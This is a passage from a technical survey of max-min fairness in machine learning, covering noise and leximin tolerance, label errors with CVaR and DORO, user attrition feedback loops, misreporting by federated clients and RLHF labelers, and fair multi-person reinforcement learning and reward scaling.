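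Neither repair would lead a developer back from model 2 to model 1, because both keep absolute priority for the worst-off. Under that priority, a small measurement error can change which model is chosen. If the developer tested the models on a hundred people from group 1, 0.60 and 0.59 would differ by one person, and that person's result would determine whether group 2's loss is 0.10 or 0.55. Henzinger and colleagues compare a solution that gives two groups utilities of 0 and 1 with one that gives both groups 0.01. Leximin picks the second, but an error of 0.01 in the estimates could make the first the right choice. Diana and colleagues had already shown that small errors for the worst-off can lead to results far from the exact solution, because every later step builds on the earlier ones.

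One response is to accept any solution that small errors could have produced. *Leximin Approximation* (2023) defines this tolerance so that the worst-off are guaranteed a value close to their best possible one. With a tolerance of 0.05, a similar definition by Henzinger and colleagues accepts both model 1 and model 2, so it doesn't help us choose between them.

Their other proposal does. At each step, it keeps every solution that is within the tolerance of the best one, then moves on to the next group. With the same tolerance, models 1 and 2 both remain after the first step, and the second step selects model 1. Unlike regret, this rule would still choose the model with losses of 0.40 and 0.35 over model 1, because a gain of 0.20 for the worst-off group is well above the tolerance. The rule seems closer to what most supporters of max-min want. Someone still has to choose the tolerance, and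 noise can change the outcome when a difference is close to the tolerance.

### A few wrong labels

When groups are fixed in advance, a wrong label does limited damage because its loss is averaged with the losses of the group's correctly labeled examples. Without fixed groups, a developer might minimize the average loss of the 5% of examples with the highest losses (conditional value at risk, or CVaR). If 2% of all labels are wrong and those examples have the highest losses, they make up 40% of the examples in that average, compared with 2% when training minimizes the average loss over all examples.

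*Contextures* (2025), a thesis by Zhai, reports a serious case of this on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. CVaR and a related method were less accurate than average-loss training, both on average and for the worst group, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. Zhai then removed the 1,000 of the 5,049 training examples that average-loss models got most wrong. Both methods then became stable and more accurate than average-loss training. When Zhai flipped 20% of the remaining labels, they became unstable again, while average-loss training was barely affected.

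Zhai and colleagues had proposed a remedy in 2021, called DORO. In each batch of examples, it ignores a small fraction with the highest losses and applies the worst-case method to the rest. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| | Average-loss training | CVaR | CVaR with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

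The gain on COMPAS is tiny. Zhai also used group labels on held-out data to choose models and settings, and found that every selection rule tried without those labels did much worse. Like other methods that discount extreme points, DORO can treat an unusual person's correct label as an error. If it ignores 2% of the examples, it can ignore a whole group that makes up 2% of the population. The 1,000 examples that Zhai removed from COMPAS may also have included many correctly labeled people whose behavior was hard to predict.

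*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) offers a way to tell a minority group apart from randomly mislabeled examples. It gives extra weight only to sets of examples that a simple rule can pick out. Such a rule can find a minority group that differs in one or two features, but it can't single out random labeling errors. The method won't help if the errors follow a pattern or if someone corrupts the data on purpose.

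### Leveling down

Leveling down means making some people worse off without making anyone better off, usually for the sake of equality. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) cites the philosopher Derek Parfit for the objection that this can't be an improvement. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argued that methods for fair machine learning often level down in practice. In an example from *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024), a developer who forces a cancer test to have equal detection rates across groups will often miss more cancers in some groups than before. Leveling down also occurred in the chest X-ray study, where methods for equalizing error rates made the model worse for every group.

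A max-min objective never rewards leveling down, because raising group 2's loss can't by itself lower group 1's. But it doesn't penalize leveling down until group 2 becomes the worst-off, which is why model 2 and the third model tie. Requiring Pareto efficiency or using leximin rules out leveling down in such ties. Choosing model 2 over model 1 makes group 2 worse off, but it isn't leveling down in the strict sense, since group 1 gains 0.01.

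The leveling-down objection does apply when someone turns max-min into a test of equality. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) does this with two criteria that check whether groups score equally on a measure related to the worst-off. It concedes that enforcing them could lower the expected utility of the worst-off individuals. As an alternative, it takes up a proposal by Mittelstadt and colleagues to require a minimum level for every group, such as a cancer detection rate of 90%. This requirement avoids leveling down, but no model can meet it if one group's cancers are too hard to detect.

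*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* suggests protecting each group with a baseline derived from what it would have without any fairness requirement. This completely rules out leveling down. But if no group may fall below its baseline, the rule also prevents the trades that max-min training is meant to allow. In the example of the ninety people and the ten, a developer bound by this rule could never switch from model A to model B.

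Training can cause leveling down even when the objective never rewards it, because training minimizes losses on examples that may be noisy or too few. Piratla and colleagues report that in the simulation with flipped labels, group DRO did worse than their method for every group, including the one it had trained on.

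## What happens when people react, by leaving or by misreporting?

Noise and wrong labels distort training by accident, but people can also change the data by how they respond to a model. They may stop using a speech recognizer that keeps getting their accent wrong, or exaggerate their losses if they know that high losses bring extra weight in training.

### The group that leaves

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modeled the first reaction. A company retrains its model in every round on data from its current users. If group $k$ has $\lambda_k$ users and a loss of $L_k$, a fraction $\nu(L_k)$ of them stay and $b_k$ new users join:

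$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu\!\left(L_k^{(t)}\right) + b_k.$$

Fewer members of a group stay when the model's loss on that group is higher. If the model is trained on average loss, a shrinking group also has less influence on the next model, so the group's loss rises again.

In a hypothetical example, a model has a single setting between 0 and 1. The best setting is 0 for group A and 1 for group B, and each group's loss is the squared distance between the model's setting and the group's best one. Training to minimize average loss picks a setting equal to B's share of the users. In each round, the fraction of a group's users who stay is one minus the group's loss, and 100 new users join each group.

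| Round | Users in A | Users in B | A's loss | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 604 | 356 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 621 | 315 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 651 | 276 | 0.09 | 0.49 |

In the first round, 256 of B's 400 users (64%) stay, and the newcomers bring the group to 356. The next model moves towards A, and more of B's users leave.

Max-min training would keep the setting at 0.5, where both groups have a loss of 0.25. B would stay at 400 users, while A would shrink towards 400. By round 4 the company would have 884 users, compared with 927 under training on the average loss, so it has a commercial reason to prefer the average.

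Two groups of 400 would also be a fixed point under average-loss training, with equal losses and as many people joining as leaving. But it is unstable. If one group gets slightly ahead by chance, its lead grows by about a quarter in each round. Hashimoto and colleagues give a general condition for $k$ equally large groups that all have the loss $L$. For strongly convex losses, the fair state is unstable if

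$$s > \frac{k\,\bigl(1-\nu(L)\bigr)}{|\nu'(L)|}.$$

Here $s$ measures how strongly a small shift in the mix of users changes the groups' losses. The right side is small when few people leave at the current loss but many more would leave if it rose. In the example $s$ is 1 and the right side is $2 \times 0.25 / 1 = 0.5$, so the condition holds. If the loss were the distance instead of its square, no retention function could make the fair state stable, because the model would jump all the way to the larger group's setting as soon as that group had one more user than the other.

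### Protecting groups without a list

For companies that don't know who belongs to which group, Hashimoto and colleagues propose an objective that, like CVaR, assumes only a minimum share $\alpha_{\min}$ for every group. It prepares for every distribution $Q$ within a certain distance of the current data $P$:

$$\min_f \sup_{Q:\, D(Q\|P)\le r} \mathbb{E}_Q[\text{loss}], \qquad r = \left(\frac{1}{\alpha_{\min}}-1\right)^2.$$

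The distance $D$ is the chi-square divergence, the average squared relative change in how common each example is. With this $r$, the set contains each group's own data, so the robust loss is an upper limit on the worst-group loss. The developer chooses a threshold $\eta$ and minimizes the average of $\max(\text{loss} - \eta, 0)^2$. Examples with a loss below $\eta$ add nothing to this average, and squaring gives extra weight to the highest losses. If the robust loss stays low enough in every round, no group's share falls below $\alpha_{\min}$, and the guarantee still holds in the next round. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is hard to check in practice.

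The first test of the method was a simulation with two equally large groups. One straight line could classify both groups accurately, but the best line for either group alone was no better than guessing for the other. Average-loss training started out fair, but in most runs one group shrank by chance and its accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. The robust objective kept accuracy at about 80%, and accuracy for the minority was still 75% when it made up only 1% of users.

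The second test used a text-autocomplete system. Hashimoto and colleagues trained simple language models on 366,361 tweets in two varieties of English, African-American English and what they call Standard-American English. They asked online workers to retype ten tweets in one of the varieties with the system's help, and collected 1,000 responses. The robust objective raised median satisfaction for African-American English, the minority variety, from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale. The share of workers who said they would use the suggestions for their own writing rose from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for Standard-American English.

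This is limited evidence about retention, because the workers were not sorted by the variety they speak and nobody observed them leaving a real service. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated the long-run user numbers from the survey answers. The workers' comments also suggest that they valued suggestions for slang more than those for common words, which the training loss didn't capture.

### When nobody counts the people who left

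Departures can also make a model look better. In the example of the ninety people and the ten, model A is wrong about six people in the small group. If those six leave, the model is right about the remaining four, so the measured worst-group loss drops from 0.60 to 0.10, the large group's loss. That is lower than model B's 0.30, although nobody's service has improved. A developer who compares models by worst-group loss among current users would therefore reward a model for driving away the people it serves worst.

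One remedy is to follow everyone who was there at the start and keep counting those who leave, at least at their last recorded loss. Their outcome after they leave depends on what they use instead, which the company usually doesn't know. Hashimoto and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring success by the largest loss of any group in any round, however few of its members remain. But the company still has to estimate that loss from its current users, and no algorithm can control the loss of a group that has almost disappeared from the data.

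### Rules that help in one round

Fairness rules that require some statistic to be equal across groups can also backfire when people react. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) showed in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* that common rules of this kind can harm the group they are meant to protect after one round of feedback, even where a lender with no such rule would have done no harm.

Suppose that repaying a loan raises a person's credit score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. A loan to someone with a 50% chance of repaying then lowers that person's score by 25 points on average. If a rule requires equal approval rates and the bank has to make many such loans to meet it, the protected group's average score falls. *The Long Arc of Fairness* (2022) describes the proposed correction of directly optimizing the improvement in that group's scores. To do this, the bank has to know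 how its decisions affect the scores. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) offers a method that uses measured outcomes instead of an assumed relationship, but collecting those outcomes takes time, and the applicants may have changed by then.

Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, studied many rounds of decisions instead of one. In each round, a decision-maker minimizes average loss subject to a fairness rule, and people stay or leave depending on how the model treats them. Under certain conditions, a group whose share starts to shrink keeps shrinking, whether the rule requires equal approval rates, equal false positive rates or the same threshold for everyone. If retention settles at 90% per round in one group and 80% in the other, and the same number of people join each group every round, the first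 group eventually becomes twice as large.

Requiring equal losses kept each group's size proportional to the number of people joining it, but only because departures depended on the loss. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a fairness rule has to equalize whatever makes people leave. The same caution applies to max-min training. If loan applicants leave because the bank turns them down, a model that accurately rejects them has a low loss but still drives them away.

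According to *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), a central finding of research on long-term fairness is that fairness in every round may not add up to fairness over the whole period. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) warns that a disadvantaged group may permanently stop using a recommender, and favors policies that keep adjusting as users change rather than fixed rules. Planning further ahead can also reduce what a decision-maker gives up to be fair. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) considers decisions that steer the population towards states where this sacrifice is smaller. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) cites an analysis of when affirmative action is beneficial in the long run despite short-term losses.

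### One false client among ten

AFL and q-FFL depend on losses that the clients compute themselves, and the server can't check them against data it never sees. Suppose ten clients have equal amounts of data, and nine of them honestly report a loss of 0.4. The tenth either has random labels, which give it a loss of 0.8, or simply invents a loss of 8. Since q-FFL weights a client by its loss to the power $q$, the tenth client's share of the total weight is:

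| | Average loss | q-FFL, $q=1$ | q-FFL, $q=5$ | AFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels, loss 0.8 | 10% | 18% | 78% | 100% |
| Invented loss of 8 | 10% | 69% | over 99.9% | 100% |

If the task is a yes-or-no question and the clients' cases look alike, random labels lead AFL to the same result as in its own example of a client with coin-toss labels, a loss of 0.69 for every client, though AFL's weights take some rounds to get there. An invented loss is worse, because no change to the model can lower it. The weight stays permanently on the client that reports it, and the model follows that client's updates.

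Even a client that is not an attacker, such as a hospital that wants the model to fit its own patients better, has a reason to overstate its loss. Ignoring unusually high losses does not solve this because, as with DORO, it can also exclude people whom the model really does serve badly. In 2018, Hashimoto and colleagues left open whether any method can both protect unknown groups and resist false data.

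### A model for each client

*Ditto* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2020) measured this tension between fairness and robustness. It used a mild setting of TERM, a successor to q-FFL that also includes AFL as a special case. The table shows the honest clients' average accuracy on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, when the other clients had false labels.

| Share of corrupted clients | None | 20% | 50% | 80% |
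|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model, average loss | 80.4% | 77.3% | 72.7% | 57.4% |
| Shared model, TERM | 80.9% | 63.6% | 56.2% | 47.8% |
| Each client trains alone | 62.8% | 62.0% | 62.7% | 60.7% |
| Ditto | 83.4% | 80.2% | 76.2% | 67.2% |

When a fifth of the clients were corrupted, the fair method lost 17 points, while average-loss training lost only three. Stronger settings of TERM did even worse. The usual defenses against corrupted clients, such as discarding unusual updates or taking the median, either made accuracy less even across the honest clients or failed to keep it high.

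Ditto gives every client a model of its own. The clients train a shared model $w^*$ as usual, and client $k$ also trains a personal model $v_k$ that stays close to it:

$$\min_{v_k} \; L_k(v_k) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert v_k - w^*\rVert^2.$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the client trains alone, and at a very large $\lambda$ it uses the shared model. In a simplified setting, Li and colleagues prove that the best $\lambda$ is smaller when clients have more data, differ more from each other or face a stronger attack. False clients can damage the shared model, but each honest client corrects its own copy with data it can trust.

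On clean data, Ditto was about five points more accurate than TERM on average, and its accuracy varied about 10% less across clients. But in another attack, false clients magnified their updates to dominate the average. When 20% of the clients on FEMNIST did this, Ditto's accuracy was 61.3%, slightly below the 62.0% that clients reached by training alone. Li and colleagues also assumed that clients choosing $\lambda$ can tell whether an attack is strong. Personal models work for keyboards, but not when the same decision has to apply to everyone.

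### Gaming human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called labelers compare a model's outputs. A reward model learns from these comparisons to predict how much people would like an output, and the developer trains a policy to produce outputs that it scores highly. Usually all the labelers influence a single policy. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that labelers who understand how the developer combines their answers may have a reason to misreport their preferences.

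In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) give an example for MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes the utility of the worst-off labeler. Two labelers care about two features of an answer, and the policy has to choose between answers $a$ and $b$.

| | Answer $a$ | Answer $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1, true utility | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Labeler 2, true utility | 0.50 | 0.375 |
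| Labeler 1, as reported | 0.00 | 0.75 |

If both are honest, the method picks $a$, where the lowest utility is 0.50. Labeler 1 can do better by pretending to dislike one of the features in $a$. The lowest reported utility is then 0 for $a$ and 0.375 for $b$, so the method picks $b$. Labeler 1 gains 0.25 by posing as the worst-off, and labeler 2, who is actually the worse off of the two under $b$, loses 0.125.

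A method is strategyproof if no labeler can ever gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with $k$ labelers achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average utility in the worst case. The proof builds on a classic voting theorem, by which a strategyproof rule must follow a single voter, possibly drawn at random, unless it only ever chooses between two fixed options. Suppose each of ten labelers has a different favorite answer, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and a compromise answer is worth 0.99 to everyone. Following any one labeler yields an average utility of about 0.1 and leaves the other nine, who are then the worst-off, with almost nothing.

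Their remedy estimates each labeler's preferences separately and takes the median for each feature. Exaggerating doesn't help, because moving a value further from the median doesn't change the median. Since the estimates are uncertain, the method also optimizes the policy for the least favorable median that fits the data. A labeler's possible gain from misreporting then shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons per labeler. This guarantee requires utilities to be linear in known features and the policy to be able to adjust each feature independently.

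The median itself is a problem for anyone who wants to protect the worst-off. If ninety labelers slightly like a feature and ten strongly dislike it, the median rating is still slightly positive. The bound on lost welfare relies on the median being close to the mean, which it isn't here.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) offers a weaker guarantee. Its method gives groups influence in proportion to their size and limits how much a group can gain by misreporting, but does not remove the incentive entirely.

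Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study a rule that picks a person at random for each question and answers as that person would. Nobody can gain by lying, and a single model can reproduce the rule's expected results. In theory, its welfare can fall arbitrarily far below the optimum, for instance when a few people feel strongly about something and most others lean slightly the other way. On real preference data, the loss compared with maximizing total welfare was smaller:

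| Preferences about | Welfare lost |
|---|---|
| Who should get a kidney | 15.7% |
| Chatbot answers | 26.0% |
| Who should get donated food | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% |

The loss was larger where majorities were narrower. Ordinary RLHF behaves much like this rule if labelers answer without noise and the model gives each answer about as often as labelers chose it. In that case labelers have no reason to lie, unlike in MaxMin-RLHF.

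But honest reporting doesn't protect the worst-off. Among 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers, the random rule left some worse off than they would have been with a model that chose its answers by coin toss. A method from Wojtowicz and colleagues can prevent this by setting a minimum welfare for each person and maximizing total welfare subject to those minimums. If the minimum is the highest level that everyone can reach at once, the result is a max-min solution in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. But the method gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below their minimum, so labeler 1 again has an incentive to pose as the worst-off.

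## What changes when a policy is trained instead of a predictor?

A predictor changes its own training data only when people react to it. A policy changes the data all the time, because its actions determine which situations come up next and who gains from them. It also raises problems that prediction mostly avoids, such as how to compare one person's rewards with another's. The objective itself looks familiar:

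$$\max_\pi \min_n V_n(\pi),$$

where $V_n(\pi)$ is the value of policy $\pi$ for person $n$.

The usual methods of reinforcement learning can't directly maximize the smallest of several people's values. *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning* (Ju, Ghosh and Shroff, 2023) explains that they work for the sum of those values because the sum behaves like a single person's reward. The agent can then find the best action in each state by adding the immediate reward to the best total it can get afterwards, without considering what happens in other states. This doesn't work for the smallest value. For example, whether a dispatcher should give the next good trip to driver A or driver B depends on how well the policy serves each of them in other states.

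### Weights for people

Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, solve the problem with a change of variables. They write about objectives, such as speed and safety for a self-driving car, but the mathematics is the same if each objective is one person's reward. Let $d(s,a)$ be the expected number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later times counting for less. If $r_n(s,a)$ is person $n$'s reward for that action, the person's value is a plain sum,

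$$V_n = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\, r_n(s,a),$$

and the max-min problem becomes

$$\max_{d \ge 0,\; c} \; c \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\, r_n(s,a) \ge c \;\text{ for every person } n,$$

$$\sum_a d(s',a) = \mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s'|s,a)\, d(s,a) \;\text{ for every state } s'.$$

Everyone's value must be at least $c$, and the developer makes $c$ as large as possible. The last condition says that the agent can be in state $s'$ only if it starts there, with probability $\mu(s')$, or arrives from a state $s$ after action $a$, with probability $P(s'|s,a)$. Since the objective and constraints are linear in $d$ and $c$, this is a linear program, and standard software can solve it if the environment is known and small enough. Dividing $d(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ gives the probability with which the policy should choose $a$ in that state.

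Every solvable linear program has a twin, called its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the dual gives

$$\max_\pi \min_n V_n(\pi) = \min_w \max_\pi \sum_n w_n V_n(\pi),$$

where the weights $w_n$ are at least zero and add up to one. So some fixed weighting of people gives the max-min value, just as fixed group weights suffice for a predictor with a convex loss.

But maximizing the weighted sum may not give the max-min policy. Park and colleagues use an example with a single state and three actions:

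| Action | Reward for person 1 | Reward for person 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| $b$ | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| $c$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The right weights are one half each. With these weights, always taking $a$ or always taking $b$ maximizes the weighted sum, but either policy leaves one person with nothing. The max-min policy flips a coin between $a$ and $b$ at every step, which gives each person 1.5 per step on average. If the agent had to take the same action every time, $c$ would be best, but it would not maximize the weighted sum under any weights.

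This resembles the example of two data points where group DRO selects a compromise model over two specialized ones. Flipping a coin to choose between the specialized models would give each point an expected loss of 0.5, lower than the compromise's 0.6. Developers rarely consider randomizing a predictor this way, but policies often choose actions at random anyway.

Park and colleagues add a small bonus for unpredictable actions so that training converges to the coin flip. With a bonus of size $\tau$, the optimal policy in the example takes $a$ and $b$ with probability $1/(2 + e^{-1/(2\tau)})$ each. At $\tau = 0.1$ that is 49.8%, close to the exact solution of 50%. At $\tau = 1$ it is only 38%, and the agent takes the compromise action 23% of the time.

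Their training algorithm doesn't need to know the environment in advance. It alternates between two steps:

1. It improves the policy for the current weighted sum of rewards, including the bonus.
2. It tries slightly different weights, estimates how the best weighted total changes, and moves the weights in the direction that lowers it.

The second step shifts weight towards people with low values, because increasing their weights raises the total less. Park and colleagues report a notable improvement over earlier methods in a test on controlling traffic lights.

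For most real problems, the linear program is too large to solve, because it has a variable for every combination of state and action. A platform with 100 taxis in 50 zones has $50^{100}$ arrangements of taxis, about $10^{170}$. Developers use neural networks for such problems, and the guarantee about weights no longer holds, because it depends on being able to mix policies. For any two policies, some policy has frequencies $d$ halfway between theirs, so everyone's value is halfway too. Averaging the parameters of two networks usually doesn't produce that policy, and one network of limited size may be unable to represent it. The developer could keep both networks and flip a coin between them at the start of each run, which would give everyone the average of the two values. Even then, training a network for given weights may not find the best policy for those weights.

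### One good and two people

Suppose a policy has one indivisible good to give away, such as a donated kidney, and it is worth 1 to either of two people. If the policy always gives it to the same person, the other has a value of 0. With a coin flip, each person's value is 0.5, the highest possible minimum. Yet after the flip, one person has the good and the other has nothing, just as before. If $R_n$ is the total reward that person $n$ actually receives, the coin flip raises

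$$\min_n \mathbb{E}[R_n] \;\text{ from 0 to 0.5, but leaves }\; \mathbb{E}\left[\min_n R_n\right] \text{ at 0.}$$

The minimum of the expectations is the outcome that the person with the worst prospects can expect, while the expectation of the minimum is the average outcome of whoever ends up worst off in each run. The expected minimum can never be higher than the lowest expectation. Each person goes through only one run, but Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2018), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for the Expected Utility of the Return*, note that most methods for several objectives start from expected rewards, and so assume that the average over many runs is what matters.

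Neither measure is obviously right. The expected minimum is 0 whether the policy flips a coin or always favors the same person, though most people would call the second policy less fair. The lowest expectation is the same for a lottery in which someone always gets nothing as for a guaranteed half share for each person. A developer could maximize the expected minimum and use the lowest expectation to break ties. This rule would select the coin flip for the kidney and half shares for a good that can be divided.

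The distinction matters little for large groups. If a thousand people's luck is independent, their average reward will be close to its expectation, so the two measures almost agree. They can differ a lot once each person counts separately, unless luck evens out over time or the policy makes sure that it does. Here is what happens with ten goods, one per day:

| Rule | Lowest expected total | Expected lowest total |
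|---|---|---|
| Always the same person | 0 | 0 |
| A new coin flip every day | 5 | 3.8 |
| Whoever has received fewer so far | 5 | 5 |

A policy that only maximizes the lowest expectation has no reason to keep track of who received what, but maximizing the expected minimum sometimes requires remembering the past. In this case, knowing the date would be enough, since the policy could give the good to person 1 on odd days and to person 2 on even days. But suppose a doctor has three doses for two patients, and each dose has a 50% chance of curing the patient who gets it. If the doses go to patients 1, 2 and 1 in a fixed order, the probability that both recover is 37.5%. If the doctor instead moves on to patient 2 as soon as patient 1 has recovered, any two successful doses are enough, and the probability rises to 50%.

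*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2023) shows that when the objective is the expected value of a nonlinear function of people's total rewards, the best action can depend on the time and the rewards so far, as well as on the current state. One way to handle this is to include everyone's running total in the state. The minimum total then becomes an ordinary reward that arrives at the end, so the usual methods work again, but with a hundred drivers and only ten income levels for each, the number of states grows by a factor of $10^{100}$.

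Training a fair policy is even harder when several agents act separately. Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness in Cooperative Multi-objective Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that each agent would have to know the total rewards that all the agents have produced together. Their method lets the agents communicate, and it did better than earlier methods on several control tasks.

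### Between the sum and the minimum

Ju and colleagues apply α-fairness, the family of rules from network engineering that also led to q-FFL, to the values of a policy. They maximize the sum of $V_n(\pi)^{1-\alpha}/(1-\alpha)$, or of $\log V_n(\pi)$ when $\alpha = 1$, and a larger $\alpha$ again moves the result towards max-min. One of their examples is two jobs that compete for a machine. If an hour on the machine is worth 4 to job 1 and 1 to job 2, the rules divide the time as follows:

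| Rule | Time for job 1 | Job 1's value | Job 2's value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum ($\alpha = 0$) | 100% | 4.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 |
| $\alpha = 1$ | 50% | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| $\alpha = 2$ | 33% | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| $\alpha = 5$ | 25% | 0.99 | 0.75 | 1.74 |
| Max-min | 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.60 |

Max-min gives the less productive job four fifths of the time because that job needs four times as long to get the same value. Going from $\alpha = 2$ to max-min lowers job 1's value by about 0.53 and raises job 2's by only 0.13.

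For a small, known environment, this is again a tractable problem in the frequencies $d(s,a)$, but it is convex instead of linear. If the environment is unknown, the agent has to learn it by acting. Ju and colleagues' algorithm keeps a range of plausible values for each reward and transition probability, and follows the policy that would be best if the most favorable values in these ranges were true. This leads the agent to try actions it knows little about. Over $K$ runs, the average shortfall against the best fair policy shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{K}$, apart from logarithmic factors, but the bound also grows with the square of the number of people.

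The formula only makes sense if all values are positive, which Ju and colleagues assume. With rewards like travel times or survey answers, someone has to decide what counts as zero.

### Whose reward is lower?

In a prediction task, every group's loss is measured in the same unit, such as the error rate, so losses can be compared across groups. Some groups may still be harder to predict for than others, which is why some methods minimize regret instead. People's rewards often have no common scale, especially when they come from a reward model.

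Reward models usually learn from comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ is

$$\sigma\bigl(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\bigr).$$

Only the difference matters. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, point out that anyone can add an arbitrary number to the rewards for a prompt, even a different one for each prompt, and the model will fit the comparisons exactly as well. The same goes for adding a number to all of one group's rewards, which can change who is worst off:

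| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Group 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Lowest reward | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Group 1 after adding 1 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Lowest reward after adding 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Max-min training picks B under the first version and A under the second, although the comparisons fit both equally well. Maximizing the sum picks B under both, because the added 1 raises the totals for A and B equally. If the constant is added to every step's reward, the problem grows with the length of the run. At $\gamma = 0.99$, adding 0.01 per step raises a person's value by 1.

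The unit of these rewards is also a problem, because it measures how consistently a group chooses, not how much its members care. A difference of 1 means that people choose the higher-reward answer 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 means 88%. If one group's labelers hurry and click more carelessly, the differences between their rewards shrink.

The three main rules need different information about the scale. The sum requires a common unit but no common zero. The α-fair rule with $\alpha = 1$ requires a zero for each person but no common unit, since doubling one person's values adds $\log 2$ to the objective under every policy. Max-min requires both a common unit and a common zero, but comparisons between answers provide neither.

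*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) handles the missing constant by assuming that each group's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the answer, with no constant added. An answer whose features are all zero then has the same reward for every group. This assumption makes comparisons between groups well defined, but it isn't evidence that the groups would be equally well off with such an answer.

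Another option is to measure rewards from a reference answer. Wang and colleagues use

$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\bigl(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\bigr),$$

the logarithm of the probability that a person would prefer the answer to the reference. To make a language model harmless, they take a refusal such as "I can't answer that" as the reference. To make it helpful, they sample 64 answers from the original model and take a reward that 85% of them fall below. They then add up the transformed rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

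The same method could combine the rewards of different people. Suppose one answer beats each of two people's references with a probability of 90%, while another beats one person's reference with a probability of 45% and the other's with 99%. The two answers have the same sum of untransformed rewards, but the first has a higher sum of transformed rewards because it is more balanced. Summing the transformed rewards is the α-fair rule with $\alpha = 1$, applied to the probabilities. But using a reference answer removes the arbitrary constant only by treating everyone as equally well off at the reference. If the original model already serves one group much worse than another, measuring from its answers hides the difference that max-min training is meant to address.

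When people give ratings instead of comparisons, a developer can correct for differences in how they use the scale. In *PEBS*, Raj estimates an offset and a slope for each rater, and moves these estimates towards the population average to make them less noisy. On PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings, this method predicted each person's held-out ratings with 8.58% less error than one that uses the same slope for everyone. Better predictions don't settle who is worse off, because someone who gives low ratings may be strict or badly served. Subtracting the offset can hide that a person is badly served, while keeping it gives strict raters priority.

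Economists have the same problem when they add up people's utilities. In *Fair Utilitarianism*, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021) propose a normalization designed so that a transfer from a rich person to a poor one raises welfare, and so that populations with more risk-averse people have lower welfare. They choose the scale partly for its ethical consequences. A developer who normalizes reward models makes a similar choice, even if it looks like a technical detail.

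### Counting what people can do

A different approach is to measure people's power instead of their satisfaction. For each possible goal $g$ of person $h$, Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, estimate the probability $V_h(g)$ that the person would reach it if they tried. Probabilities have a natural zero and a natural maximum, so nobody can dominate the total by having enormous rewards. The person's power, in bits, is

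$$W_h = \log_2 \sum_g V_h(g)^\zeta.$$

With $\zeta = 2$, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has a power of 1 bit. A person who can choose between two coin tosses, each with two possible outcomes, can reach each of four goals with probability one half. Their power is $\log_2(4 \times 0.5^2) = 0$ bits, which is lower because the outcomes are less reliable.

Heitzig and Potham (2026) combine people's power by maximizing $-\sum_h 2^{-\xi W_h}$, where $W_h$ is person $h$'s power in bits and a larger $\xi$ gives more protection to the least powerful. At $\xi = 1$, taking away someone's last choice between two options, which reduces their power from 1 bit to 0, outweighs any gain for one other person who also has 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham prove that this loss outweighs any gains for up to $2^\xi - 1$ such people, which is seven at $\xi = 3$ and more than a thousand at $\xi = 10$.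 The rule approaches max-min as $\xi$ grows, but at any finite value, gains for enough other people can outweigh one person's loss.

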